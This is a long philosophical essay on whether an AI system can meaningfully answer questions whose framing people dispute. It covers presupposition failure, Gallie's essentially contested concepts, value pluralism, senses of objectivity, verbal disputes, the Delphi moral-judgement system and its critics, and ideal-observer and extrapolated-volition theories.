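# Whether an AI system can give a meaningful answer to a question whose framing people dispute

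## What it means for people to dispute the framing of a question

The framing of a question consists of its key words, what it takes for granted, and the options or comparisons it offers. People often disagree about the framing as well as the answer. A framing is disputed when some of the people concerned reject it and so would not accept any direct answer as settling the matter. People now ask AI systems such questions, and it is far from obvious that an AI system can give a meaningful, objective or fair answer.

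Take the question "Should universities discriminate against white applicants to make up for past injustice?" Someone who supports counting race in admissions cannot comfortably say yes, because she does not think that the policy discriminates against anyone. In her view it corrects for obstacles that other applicants never faced. She cannot say no either, since everyone would hear that as opposition to the policy. Her opponent has no such trouble: he says no and means it. Now turn the wording round: "Should universities take account of the obstacles that black applicants have had to overcome?" This time the opponent is stuck. A no makes him sound indifferent to hardship, and a yes sounds like support for racial preferences, which he thinks unjust. (He may be quite happy to count hardship, for applicants of every race.)

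A yes or no from a third party, human or machine, does little to help these two, because they disagree about whether "discriminate" is the right word and neither answer would settle that. If the third party answers no to the first question, the supporter learns mainly that the third party has accepted her opponent's description of the policy. She will dispute that description instead of considering the answer.

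### Four ways to dispute a framing

People may dispute a question's framing because they reject a presupposition, something the question takes for granted and that must hold for a direct answer to be true. "Why did the rise in the minimum wage destroy so many jobs?" presupposes that the rise destroyed jobs. An economist who looked for the losses and found none cannot give a cause for them. Presuppositions can also contain moral judgments, as the word "stolen" does in "When will the museum return the stolen sculptures?"

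Some questions rely on a contested concept, such as whether a country is democratic if the same party has won every free election for fifty years. Two people may know everything about who stood, who voted and who counted the votes, and still disagree about the answer because they disagree about what democracy requires.

An underspecified question leaves open a choice, such as a measure or a time span, on which the answer depends. One example is "Has poverty fallen?" If everyone's real income doubles, poverty falls when the poverty line is a fixed sum, but stays the same when the line is a fraction of the median income. The answer can also depend on whether poverty is measured as a share of the population or as a number of people. If a country grows from 100 million people to 200 million while the share in poverty drops from 20% to 15%, the number of poor people rises from 20 million to 30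 million. Often nobody objects to an underspecified question until two people notice that they have made different choices and each insists on their own.

People may dispute the options a question offers or the comparison it makes. "Should the city hire more police or put up with more crime?" omits the option of spending the money on street lighting and drug treatment, which a resident might prefer. The comparison may also be unstated. When asked whether sanctions against a foreign government worked, one person may compare them with doing nothing and another with negotiation.

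Real questions mix these kinds of dispute. In the admissions case, whether the presupposition (that the policy discriminates) is true depends on a contested concept (discrimination). The kinds are still worth distinguishing because different things would settle them. Good data on employment might settle the dispute about the minimum wage question. Naming a measure may be enough for the poverty question, and adding an option may be enough for the police question. It is hard to think of any finding or clarification that would settle the dispute about the democracy question.

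### Gallie on contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, W. B. Gallie (1956) tried to explain why some disputes of this last sort never end. He began with a picture that someone calls an oil painting. A critic may object that the artist used tempera, but both of them know how to use the words. If someone calls the picture a work of art, the critic may reject the speaker's whole way of using the term. Gallie counted art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life among the essentially contested concepts, which are evaluative concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses".

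His main illustration is an imaginary sport, something like skittles. The league has no points and no judges, and the champions are simply whoever plays the game best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, others for swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their own side the champions, and they do so because they believe it, with no thought of merely joining the majority. From this Gallie drew seven conditions:

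1. The concept is a term of appraisal, which credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can describe it in rival ways, by ranking the parts differently, and no ranking is absurd at the outset.
4. The achievement is open: it changes with circumstances, and nobody can predict or prescribe how.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of the criteria that they apply.
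6. All the parties trace the concept back to an original exemplar whose authority they acknowledge.
7. It is plausible that their continuing competition sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as anything could.

Gallie's first five conditions define the concept. He added the other two to answer the objection that people in endless disputes are often just muddled and use one word for two things. For example, a team that wants to bowl fast and a team that wants to bowl straight seem to have no reason to quarrel. Gallie replies that both learned the game from the same admired team and disagree about what made it great.

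Democracy is an example from outside sport. Gallie listed three descriptions of it: the power of the majority to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of every citizen to reach political office, and the continuous participation of citizens in political life at all levels. A country can do well on one and poorly on another. Very different movements claim descent from the same exemplar, a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality that includes the French Revolution. He thought social justice has only two rival descriptions: giving individuals what they merit, and having people co-operate and share the product so that everyone who co-operates can live a worthwhile life.

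On Gallie's account, an argument over a contested concept can still give some people good reason to change sides without compelling everyone who follows it. He imagined a wavering supporter of one team who watches another team play, sees a merit in the original exemplar that he had undervalued, and changes sides. Committed supporters of the first team see the same performance and are shaken but not converted. The waverer's change is reasonable, given what he already believed and valued, even though no general principle shows that the second team is the best.

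Gallie admitted that none of his examples fits the conditions perfectly. Art has several independent traditions, while the sixth condition requires a single exemplar. The seventh condition looks weakest. Gallie wondered whether competition over "democracy" develops the democratic tradition or only increases hostility between nations, and he declined to predict which. The first condition also seems too narrow, because it covers only terms of praise. "Discrimination" is a term of blame, and the dispute over it has a similar structure. The conditions are probably more useful as a checklist than as a strict definition. They at least show that a heated argument over a word is not enough to make a concept essentially contested. If the parties share no exemplar, they may have two different concepts and would do better to use two words.

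### Value pluralism, relativism and disagreement about facts

Gallie's account concerns the use of words. It leaves open whether the values behind the rival uses are real, and whether the parties can be right or wrong. Isaiah Berlin, the political philosopher and historian of ideas, championed value pluralism, the influential view that there are several real values that can conflict and cannot be reduced to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* contrasts this with monism, the view that there is only one ultimate value.

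Berlin used "monism" more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him summarises it as three claims: every genuine question has exactly one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. Berlin denied all three. He thought liberty can conflict with equality, and mercy with justice, without anyone misunderstanding either value, and that neither value always takes priority. He also held that no common scale measures such values against each other, which anyone who believes in a single right answer has to address.

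In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, an extract from his last essay, Berlin (1998) rejected the common view that this is relativism, the idea that values hold only relative to a person's or a culture's outlook. For him, a relativist treats a preference for kindness or for concentration camps like a preference for coffee with or without milk. He also claimed that the number of human values is finite (perhaps 26, 74 or 122), and that a person who does not pursue one of them can still understand why somebody else does.

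Mutual understanding supports Berlin's distinction less than he wanted, because it cannot by itself separate pluralism from a mere difference in taste. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a man who takes his coffee white can easily understand someone who takes it black. Two of Berlin's early critics, Leo Strauss and Arnaldo Momigliano, saw no difference between his pluralism and relativism. A pluralist can draw a firmer line by holding that some values have a claim on everyone, including people who do not recognise them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral pluralism* (1998) likewise distinguishes pluralism by its rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. A pluralist who accepts such constraints can call some answers to a moral question wrong while allowing that several others are defensible.

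Pluralism and relativism both concern disagreements that can remain after people agree on the facts. Suppose two people argue over whether students admitted under a race-conscious policy graduate as often as their classmates. University records could settle that, once the two agree on which students to compare. Even if they accept every figure, one may still put equal treatment of each applicant first while the other puts repairing past wrongs first. A pluralist would say that both values are real and that either choice gives something up. A relativist would say that each person is right by their own standards and that there is no further standard by which either could be right.

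Confusing disagreements about facts with disagreements about values does harm. Someone who treats the graduation rates as a matter of values excuses an error that anybody could check. Treating the choice between equal treatment and repair as a matter of fact hides that people have to make that choice based on their values.

### What one could ask of an answer

People who say that an AI system "cannot really answer" a disputed question may mean that it fails in quite different ways. There are at least five standards for judging an answer, and an answer can meet some of them but not others.

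At a minimum, an answer must be intelligible and capable of being true or false. Even this standard is hard to apply when a question presupposes something false, because philosophers disagree about whether a direct answer is then false or neither true nor false. The answer should also respond to what the person asked. "Some universities have counted race as one factor among many" is true, but it doesn't answer someone who wants to know whether they should. People also want an answer to be objective, which has several meanings, and fair, so that no position is treated worse than it deserves. Finally, they want it to be useful to the person who asked. A student preparing for a debate and an admissions officer drafting a policy might type the same words and need very different replies. Usefulness can conflict with fairness, because a reply that both sides find fair may be too vague to help either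 the student or the officer.

"Objective" needs the most explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes the general idea as freedom from the influence of particular perspectives, value judgements, community bias or personal interests. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2004) observed that calling something objective is partly rhetorical, a way of saying "I endorse this and you should too". Limiting herself to senses that people can check in practice, she also found eight other meanings. Two concern how people interact with the world, three how an individual reasons, and three how a group reaches a result.

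| Sense | What one checks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulable | People can use the result as a tool and get reliable effects | Scientists use electrons to make images of other things |
| Convergent | Several independent methods lead to the same result | A birdwatcher identifies a species by its colouring and its song |
| Detached | The thinker does not let wishes stand in for evidence | A researcher reports the result she had hoped not to find |
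| Value-free | No values enter the reasoning at all | A scientist tries to keep every personal judgement out of her work |
| Value-neutral | The thinker takes a balanced position across a range of values | A reviewer surveys a literature without taking sides |
| Procedural | Whoever carries out the procedure gets the same outcome | Two people mark a multiple-choice test with the same key |
| Concordant | Competent observers agree when someone polls them | Several witnesses describe an event in the same way |
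| Interactive | People argue through their differences and then agree | Scientists share data and criticise each other's theories |

Douglas argued that none of these senses of objectivity reduces to another, and that each is a matter of degree. The differences matter for AI. Everyone who marks a multiple-choice test arrives at the same score, but somebody chose the questions and the pass mark, and those choices reflect values. Similarly, a machine that gave every user the same reply about university admissions would be objective in the procedural sense, but the reply could still be one-sided. Agreement between observers has a similar weakness, because they may share a bias.

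Douglas thought the value-free ideal was a mistake even for scientists, because they have to judge which errors would be worse, and nobody else can examine those judgements when they are hidden. She was more sympathetic to value-neutrality where the conflict is legitimate, such as that between industrial jobs and the environmental harm the industry may cause. But she did not want anyone to balance racist values against other values. That restriction seems right, but it raises the dispute over framing again. Some people on each side of the admissions debate accuse the other side of racism, so anyone who decides that the debate calls for balance has already rejected part of what those people are saying.

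### How a language model comes to answer as it does

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is an AI system trained on text to produce text. Its developer first trains it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, from which it learns many facts and common ways of framing questions. People then compare answers, and the developer trains the model further to make answers like the ones they preferred more probable. If those people like balance, caution or directness, its answers will tend to have those qualities. Finally, the developer or the company that runs the chatbot places standing instructions ahead of the user's question, and these may direct the model to stay out of political disputes. A company can do all of this without deciding whether a question with a disputed framing has an answer. There are four main views on that. The first is that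 such a question has no answer until people agree on the framing. The second is that there is a right framing and a right answer, however many people reject them. The third is that an answer is meaningful once it states its assumptions. The fourth is that a good answer is one the opposing sides can accept.

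## The view that such a question has no answer until people agree on it

Sceptics about disputed framings hold that such a question has no answer until people agree on the framing, and that an AI system that answers anyway has only adopted one side's framing. Most of the philosophers whose arguments support this view were writing about other questions, such as whether numbers exist or whether the king of France is bald. Some of the arguments are about the question itself and would apply equally to a human expert, while others are about the AI system and would apply even if everyone agreed on the framing.

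### False presuppositions

Bertrand Russell thought that the sentence "The present king of France is bald" is false because France has no king. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* explains that Russell took "The F is G" to mean that there is exactly one F and that it is G, so the sentence is false if there is no F. P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that someone who says this presupposes that there is a king rather than claiming it, and since there is no king, she has said nothing true or false. *Presuppositions, negation, and existence* quotes him as saying that "the question of whether it's true or false simply doesn't arise".

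The difference matters for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a rise in the minimum wage destroyed no jobs, and someone asks "Did the job losses from the rise fall mainly on the young?" On Russell's analysis, "yes" is false. "No" is true if it only denies that there were job losses that fell mainly on the young, but most listeners would conclude that older workers lost their jobs. On Strawson's analysis, neither answer is true or false, which would support the sceptic's view.

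Ordinary judgement doesn't consistently favour either Russell or Strawson. In *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, Stephen Yablo notes that "The king of France is behind that door" strikes people as simply false, as Strawson himself had noticed. Kai von Fintel's explanation is that such a sentence is wrong in two ways: there is no king, and the sentence is also untrue for a reason that doesn't depend on this (here, presumably, that no king of any country is behind the door). Russell thought little depended on the dispute. Tensmeyer (2012) reports in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work* that Russell treated the definition of "false" as a matter of linguistic convenience.

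A bigger problem for the sceptic is that "The rise destroyed no jobs" is true on both accounts, and the person who asked learns something more important from it than what she wanted to know. When neither "yes" nor "no" is true, the respondent can still give an informative answer by rejecting the question's premise.

This reply works less well when the question presupposes a moral judgement. If someone asks when the museum will return the stolen sculptures, a respondent who denies that anyone stole them sides with the museum, and one who names a date sides with its critics. Here the sceptic can say that no evidence would settle who is right, but needs a different argument to support that claim.

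### Choosing a framework

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), Rudolf Carnap observed that people have to adopt new rules to talk about a new kind of entity. He called these rules a linguistic framework. People can then ask internal questions, which they answer by logic or observation under those rules. "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" is an internal question for anyone who talks about physical things. An external question is about the framework as a whole, such as whether the world of physical things is real. Realists say it is, while subjective idealists disagree, and Carnap thought they had argued for centuries without result because the question "is framed in a wrong way". For a scientist, something is real if it has a place in the framework, so asking whether the framework itself is real makes no sense. People can only make a practical decision about whether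 to adopt it.

The sceptic extends this to politics, using the country where one party has won every free election for fifty years. Some political scientists call a country a democracy only once a government has lost an election and left office. Others require only that elections are free. Either rule easily settles whether this country is a democracy. The sceptic holds that which rule captures real democracy is an external question, and that there is nothing to discover.

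Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, reports that philosophers widely regard Carnap's distinction as refuted, largely because of W. V. Quine, although Bird thinks Quine left its central points untouched. Quine argued that people cannot cleanly separate choosing a language from forming beliefs about the world, because they revise both in light of experience. This seems right about democracy. If parties that had never lost an election usually cancelled the first one they expected to lose, that would be a good reason to prefer the stricter rule. Such evidence wouldn't prove the rule correct, but the example shows that a practical decision need not be arbitrary.

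It is also unclear whether people who dispute a framing are using different frameworks. Matti Eklund takes a Carnapian framework to be simply a natural language, such as English, though Broughton (2021) opposes this reading in *Carnapian frameworks*. If Eklund is right, two English speakers who argue about democracy already share a framework, and their question is internal to it. The sceptic therefore needs a narrower notion of a framework and a way to tell when two people have different ones.

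### Banning the disputed word

David Chalmers offers a view close to this in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). A dispute is verbal, roughly, when two people disagree about a sentence wholly because they disagree about what one of its words means. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Whether he goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being to the north of the squirrel, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

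Most disputes are harder to diagnose, so Chalmers proposes a test:

1. Ban the disputed word, together with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary about which the two people still disagree, and which is part of the original dispute. Roughly, this means that if they came to agree about the new sentence, either way, they would (if reasonable) agree about the old one.
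3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly about words. If there is none, it was, unless the language has run out of words in which to state the disagreement.

One way to test whether the dispute over "Does the admissions policy discriminate against white applicants?" is merely verbal is to bar the policy's supporter and opponent from using the words "discriminate" and "bias". They agree that the university counts race as one factor, and that some of the white applicants it rejected would have got in if it didn't. But they still disagree about whether the university ought to give no weight to race. That seems to be most of what they were arguing about, so the dispute is not merely verbal.

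If "ought" is banned along with "fair", "right" and "unjust", the two could agree on every effect the policy has on every applicant and still disagree, with no words left to state their disagreement. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute, meaning a substantive dispute that nobody can restate in more basic terms. He thinks such disputes are rare and that moral disputes are plausible examples.

So by this test, moral disputes are not empty, but some others are. Chalmers finds it hard to identify any non-verbal disagreement about whether Pluto is a planet, other than disagreements about how astronomers should talk. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, writes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. But the person who does so has answered the question. James did this when he told the quarrelling party exactly how the man had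 moved, since there was nothing more to know.

The sceptic faces two further difficulties. The first, which Chalmers points out, is that no sentence is verbal in itself, because whether a dispute over it is verbal depends on who is arguing. Two philosophers may disagree about whether people could have free will if earlier events fixed everything they did, yet agree entirely about how much blame people deserve. Their dispute may well be verbal. Another pair may disagree about blame too, so their dispute may not be. The second difficulty is that a chatbot usually hears from one person and has to guess who is on the other side.

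The other difficulty is that people may agree on a sentence only because they mean different things by it. Two members of an admissions committee might both endorse "Our policy is fair", one meaning that it treats applicants equally and the other that it repairs past wrongs. If the sceptic says that a question has an answer once people agree on the wording, then these two have an answer, even though they still disagree about what fairness requires.

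### Arguing over what a word should mean

Even a dispute about a word can be worth having. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued that people often use a word to press for a particular way of using it, without explicitly discussing the word. They called this metalinguistic negotiation. Suppose one sports editor says of a champion racehorse, "This horse is an athlete," and another says, "No, it isn't." Both know how fast it runs and how it trains. If they are choosing the athlete of the year, their disagreement is real and affects whether the horse can win.

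Chalmers largely accepts this point. Whether a community counts an act as "torture" can greatly affect people's attitudes towards it, and he describes the dispute over Pluto as a debate about how people ought to use the word "planet", given its scientific and cultural roles. He regards such questions as substantive, although the answers may depend on people's purposes and values. The same applies to "discriminate". Where the law forbids discrimination, people who argue over whether a policy counts as discrimination are partly arguing over whether to forbid it.

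Philosophers who try to improve concepts in this way call their work conceptual engineering. Sally Haslanger, for example, asks what practical purpose the words "race" and "gender" serve, and which meanings would serve it best. A common objection, which Strawson made against Carnap, is that anyone who replaces a concept has changed the subject. One reply is that the subject stays the same as long as the new concept serves the same purpose as the old one. The objection matters in practice for AI systems. A chatbot that substitutes a tidier definition of "discriminate" without saying so may answer a question that nobody asked, but that doesn't mean the original question had no answer.

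### Moral sentences that state no facts

For moral questions, the sceptic can appeal to expressivism, the view that calling something wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. A. J. Ayer gave an early version in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that someone who tells a thief "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the thief stole it, and that "wrongly" adds disapproval, much as a tone of horror would. If Ayer is right, no answer to "Should universities count race in admissions?" is true. A person could still reply by expressing an attitude, which a model without attitudes couldn't do.

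If moral statements express attitudes rather than facts, as Ayer held, then "Is it wrong to torture children for fun?" has no answer either, though hardly anybody disputes how that question is framed. Agreement cannot turn an attitude into a fact, so an expressivist like Ayer has no reason to think that moral questions gain answers once people agree on a framing.

Later expressivists also had to explain moral reasoning. Peter Geach pointed out that someone with no objection to lying can accept "If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong". She expresses no disapproval of lying, yet her sentence and "Lying is wrong" together entail that getting your little brother to lie is wrong. Simon Blackburn developed quasi-realism to explain this and other ways in which people talk as if there were moral facts. On his view, saying "It is true that cruelty is wrong" is just saying that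 cruelty is wrong, and someone who adds that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it is also expressing disapproval of cruelty in that imagined case.

Critics doubt that Blackburn can recover every feature of ordinary moral talk he wants to, especially its logic. If he can, expressivists may call moral answers true or mistaken and argue about them like anyone else. The sceptic could then object only that a model has no attitudes to express, which is an argument about the model and not about whether the question has an answer.

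### Delphi and its critics

The best-known attempt to have a machine answer moral questions directly is Delphi, an experimental system that the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations. Users typed in an action and got back a short verdict. Delphi labelled "killing a bear" wrong, killing one to save a child OK, and killing one to please a child wrong. On situations outside its training data, its verdicts matched people's judgements 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, matched them 60.2% of the time when given no examples and 82.8% when given thirty.

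Delphi also made bizarre mistakes. It rated practising the drums as okay at 12:15pm and rude at 12:30pm. It rated genocide as wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that users soon got racist and sexist verdicts from it, and that a disclaimer appeared on the website within days. A better model might avoid all this, so the sceptic needs an objection that would still apply to a more accurate model.

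One example that Talat, Blix and colleagues gave in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021, revised 2022) concerns the word "should". "Should I do my homework?" can mean "Would it satisfy my desires?", "Would it serve my goals?" or "Do the rules require it?", and they regard only the last as a possible ethical question. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is sensible medical advice but hardly a moral judgement. The reply didn't show which kind of question Delphi had answered.

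Talat and colleagues object mainly to averaging moral opinions. In 1907 Francis Galton described a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. The ox had a single weight that anyone could check. Talat and colleagues argue that moral questions have no such answer, and that pooling moral opinions as if they were guesses is a category error. The average often reflects the majority or the status quo. A model trained on public opinion in parts of Europe where most residents are hostile to Roma people could learn that hostility. Averaging also leaves no room for debate, through which moral views change.

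Jiang and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper, comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's beliefs in many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They said that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority. They took no side on whether averaging people's judgements brings us closer to moral truth. People who believe in moral truths, they said, could hope that it does, just as averaging many guesses comes close to the number of marbles in a jar. People who don't could treat the judgements as raw material for a morality that humans construct. They added that conflicts among the judgements are no objection, since moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles.

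The comparison with a survey is half right. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) describes a test with standardised morality questionnaires, in which Delphi tended to mirror the moral principles associated with the demographic groups that had labelled its data. A survey would also reflect its respondents' views, but it would report that most of them think something is wrong, while Delphi's output was "It's wrong". The comparison with the marbles is worse, because averaging removes only errors that point in different directions, so a prejudice that most of the crowd shares remains.

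Jiang and colleagues did not always defer to popular opinion. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make statements such as "Poor people have the right to own property", and counted each one Delphi rejected as an error. Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements, but only 0.2% when "have the right" was changed to "should have the right". The original wording can describe either the world as it is or a moral standard, so some of the "errors" may have been judgments about whether people actually have a right, rather than whether they should.

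*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a journal version, opens by observing that millions of people already rely on AI systems such as chatbots as decision aids. That reliance makes it harder to treat a verdict as only a survey result, whatever the system's developers intend. Still, Delphi is weak evidence about disputed framings. Divisive issues such as capital punishment were deliberately left out of one of its data sources, and it could return only a brief verdict, while today's chatbots can ask which "should" a user means.

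### Whether a model's words refer or assert anything

Talat and colleagues also argue, drawing on work by Emily Bender and others, that language models mimic language without understanding it or intending to communicate. This objection applies to every answer a model gives. Strawson's account of language strengthens it, because he holds that people use sentences to make statements. The teaching notes *Strawson on Referring* put this as "Sentences don't mean: people do." If nobody is using the sentence a model produces, perhaps nobody has stated anything true or false.

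Part of the dispute is about whether a model's words refer, that is, pick out things in the world. Hilary Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm" because he relied on other people who could. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that something similar may hold for a model trained only on text, which has never seen an elm. The text it learns from has a history that connects its words to things, and this may be enough for the model's words to refer. However, Putnam intended to use the word as other people did, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything.

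To assert something, a speaker must do more than use words that refer to things. The speaker must present the claim as true and be answerable if it is false. Talat and colleagues stress that the people who supplied Delphi's training data could each defend their own judgements, but nobody holds or answers for the mixture of judgements that Delphi produced.

An AI system may have no intentions, but this matters less for factual questions than it seems. A railway timetable has none either, yet travellers can learn from it when a train leaves because the company keeps it accurate and handles complaints. Developers can take responsibility for a chatbot's answers in much the same way. Readers can also understand and check the sentence "The rise destroyed no jobs", whatever produced it. Moral advice is harder, since a person may want it from someone who has faced similar choices and will stand by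 what they say. A model may be unable to offer that, but it can offer reasons, and whether an argument is valid doesn't depend on who or what produced it.

### Where the sceptic is right

The sceptic is right about questions whose every direct answer presupposes something false. "Why did the minimum wage destroy jobs?" is such a question if it destroyed none. The problem comes from the false presupposition rather than from disagreement, so agreement would not fix it. Even if everyone believed that jobs were lost, there would still be no losses to explain. The sceptic is also right about merely verbal disputes, in which nothing remains to discover once somebody has described the facts without the disputed word.

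Contested concepts such as democracy are the difficult case. Evidence alone cannot settle which of the rival criteria to use, so the sceptic concludes that a question about such a concept has no answer as it stands. That follows only if none of the criteria is the correct one, and many philosophers believe that some ways of framing a question are correct even when many people reject them.

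## The view that there is a right framing and a right answer

Realists about disputed framings hold that some framings are better than others, and that people can find out which through inquiry. For centuries, European doctors asked which of a patient's four humours (blood, phlegm, black bile and yellow bile) was out of balance. Nearly everyone accepted that framing, but it was wrong because humours don't cause illness, and the agreement only made doctors confident in treating an imbalance that didn't exist.

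Realists think an AI system that gets a badly framed question should say that the framing is mistaken and answer a better question. A doctor asked about black bile today would likewise reject the framing and explain what is making the patient ill. The answer may annoy people who like the old framing, but that doesn't affect whether it is true.

One framing can be better than another because its presuppositions are true. It can also be better because its key words group things that have a lot in common, so that learning about one teaches people about the rest, or because it offers the comparison that matters for the asker's purpose. The realist thinks people can investigate whether a framing has these advantages.

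### Whether a whale is a fish

In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a whale was a fish. State law required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in New York, to protect the public from contaminated oil. *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, from the Historical Society of the New York Courts, recounts that Samuel Judd had bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil, and an inspector, James Maurice, sued to collect the penalty of $25 a barrel. Judd argued that whale oil is not fish oil. Maurice's lawyers showed that people commonly used "fish oil" to include whale oil, and they cited scripture. Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history, testified for Judd that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". The jury found for Maurice after 15 minutes.

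The historian D. Graham Burnett (2009), who wrote a book about the trial, describes four groups with relevant knowledge: ordinary New Yorkers, naturalists, whalemen and fishermen, and the merchants who traded in whale and fish products. Each group's account of what whales were was plausible and suited its members' work and principles. Taxonomy was still messy and contested, so the naturalists could not speak for a settled science.

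Later biology gave Mitchill far better support than he had at the trial. After Darwin, biologists came to classify animals by descent, and fossils and DNA show that whales descend from land mammals and that their closest living relatives are hippos. The same work changed the question by showing that "fish" doesn't name a complete branch of the family tree, though the word is still useful in a kitchen. A tuna shares a more recent ancestor with a whale than with a shark, so a group that contained every fish and all the descendants of their common ancestor would also contain whales and people. Mitchill's sentence still holds, because by descent a whale is exactly as much a fish as a man is. The people in the courtroom could not have reached these conclusions by agreeing on how to use a word.

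The law was meant to catch contaminated oil, and that didn't require the biologist's answer. If whale oil went into the same lamps as fish oil and dealers could adulterate it in the same ways, there was the same reason to inspect it. So the jury may well have been right that the statute covered whale oil, even though Mitchill was right that a whale is not a fish. The legislature soon limited inspection to fish liver oil. The judge took this as a sign that the old law had covered whale oil, and refused Judd a new trial.

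The realist should therefore make the more plausible claim that, given a purpose, there is a fact about which framing serves it, rather than claim that one classification is right for every purpose. But this isn't enough to settle disputes about "discrimination" or "democracy". Nobody at the whale trial objected to clean oil or accurate zoology, whereas people who argue about discrimination disagree about which treatment to forbid. To show that their question has a right answer, the realist has to explain how a value judgement can be right.

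### What a moral answer could be right about

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. On this view, slavery was wrong even in societies where almost everyone accepted it, and the abolitionists discovered that it was wrong.

David Enoch argues for this view in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). When two friends want to spend an afternoon differently, each ought to give the other's preference equal weight, and tossing a coin would be fair. But if one of them wants to spend it tormenting a cat, the other has no reason to toss a coin. So a moral disagreement seems to be more than a clash of preferences. The argument works well against the crudest opposing view, that moral judgements are just likes and dislikes. It has less force against Blackburn's quasi-realism, since a quasi-realist can also disapprove of using a coin toss to decide whether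 to be cruel.

If moral realism is true, an AI system's moral answer could be correct in the way that "Whales are mammals" is. Explaining how a machine, or anyone else, would detect the moral facts is still hard. Some philosophers have tried to make this easier by tying moral truth to the reactions of an idealised judge.

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is, roughly, to say that any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows every nonmoral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, the restriction to nonmoral facts keeps the definition from being circular, since it would otherwise define "right" using an observer who already knows what is right.

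In Firth's theory, acts are right because the observer would approve of them, so the theory is not moral realism in the strict sense. But the answer doesn't depend on what any actual person thinks. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory by arguing that it can explain how people genuinely disagree. If "It's wrong" just meant "I disapprove of it", both sides in a moral argument could be right. On Firth's account, they make incompatible claims about the same kind of observer, so they can't both be right.

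Firth's ideal observer is a little like the AI people hope for, with enormous knowledge and nothing to gain. But two observers with all of Firth's traits might react differently to race-conscious admissions, because one is moved more by unequal treatment and the other by unrepaired injustice. Firth's theory gives a verdict only if all ideal observers would agree, so in that case it would give none on the policy. Ideal observers are also hypothetical, so nobody can ask them whether they agree.

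Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, replaced the single observer with humanity as it might become. He was looking for a goal to give a superintelligent AI. He started with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes that cohere.

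Yudkowsky expected the extrapolation to run into difficulties, and named three of them:

- **Spread:** what someone would want is unpredictable.
- **Muddle:** someone's wishes contradict each other, as when he would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
- **Distance:** the result is hard to explain to the person as he is now.

A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one of 60%, so coherence is not a majority vote. Steering humanity towards a particular future also takes more agreement than ruling one out. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI must not guess, but should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down.

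One could apply the idea to a disputed framing by asking which question the two sides would ask if they were wiser and better informed. But the answer would then depend on agreement again, this time among hypothetical people. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist preoccupied by a mathematical puzzle. It is far from obvious that their wishes would become more alike if they knew more.

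Yudkowsky also thought that humans should not treat each other this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should drop the matter, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. A chatbot today seems closer to the friend than to the superintelligence. It can tell the supporter of an admissions policy a fact she has missed, but it should not tell her what she would believe if she were wiser.

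### True answers that pick no winner

Ruth Chang's work gives a reason to doubt that value pluralism rules out objective answers. Even if equal treatment and the repair of past wrongs are both real values, and no common scale measures them, there may still be a truth about how they compare.

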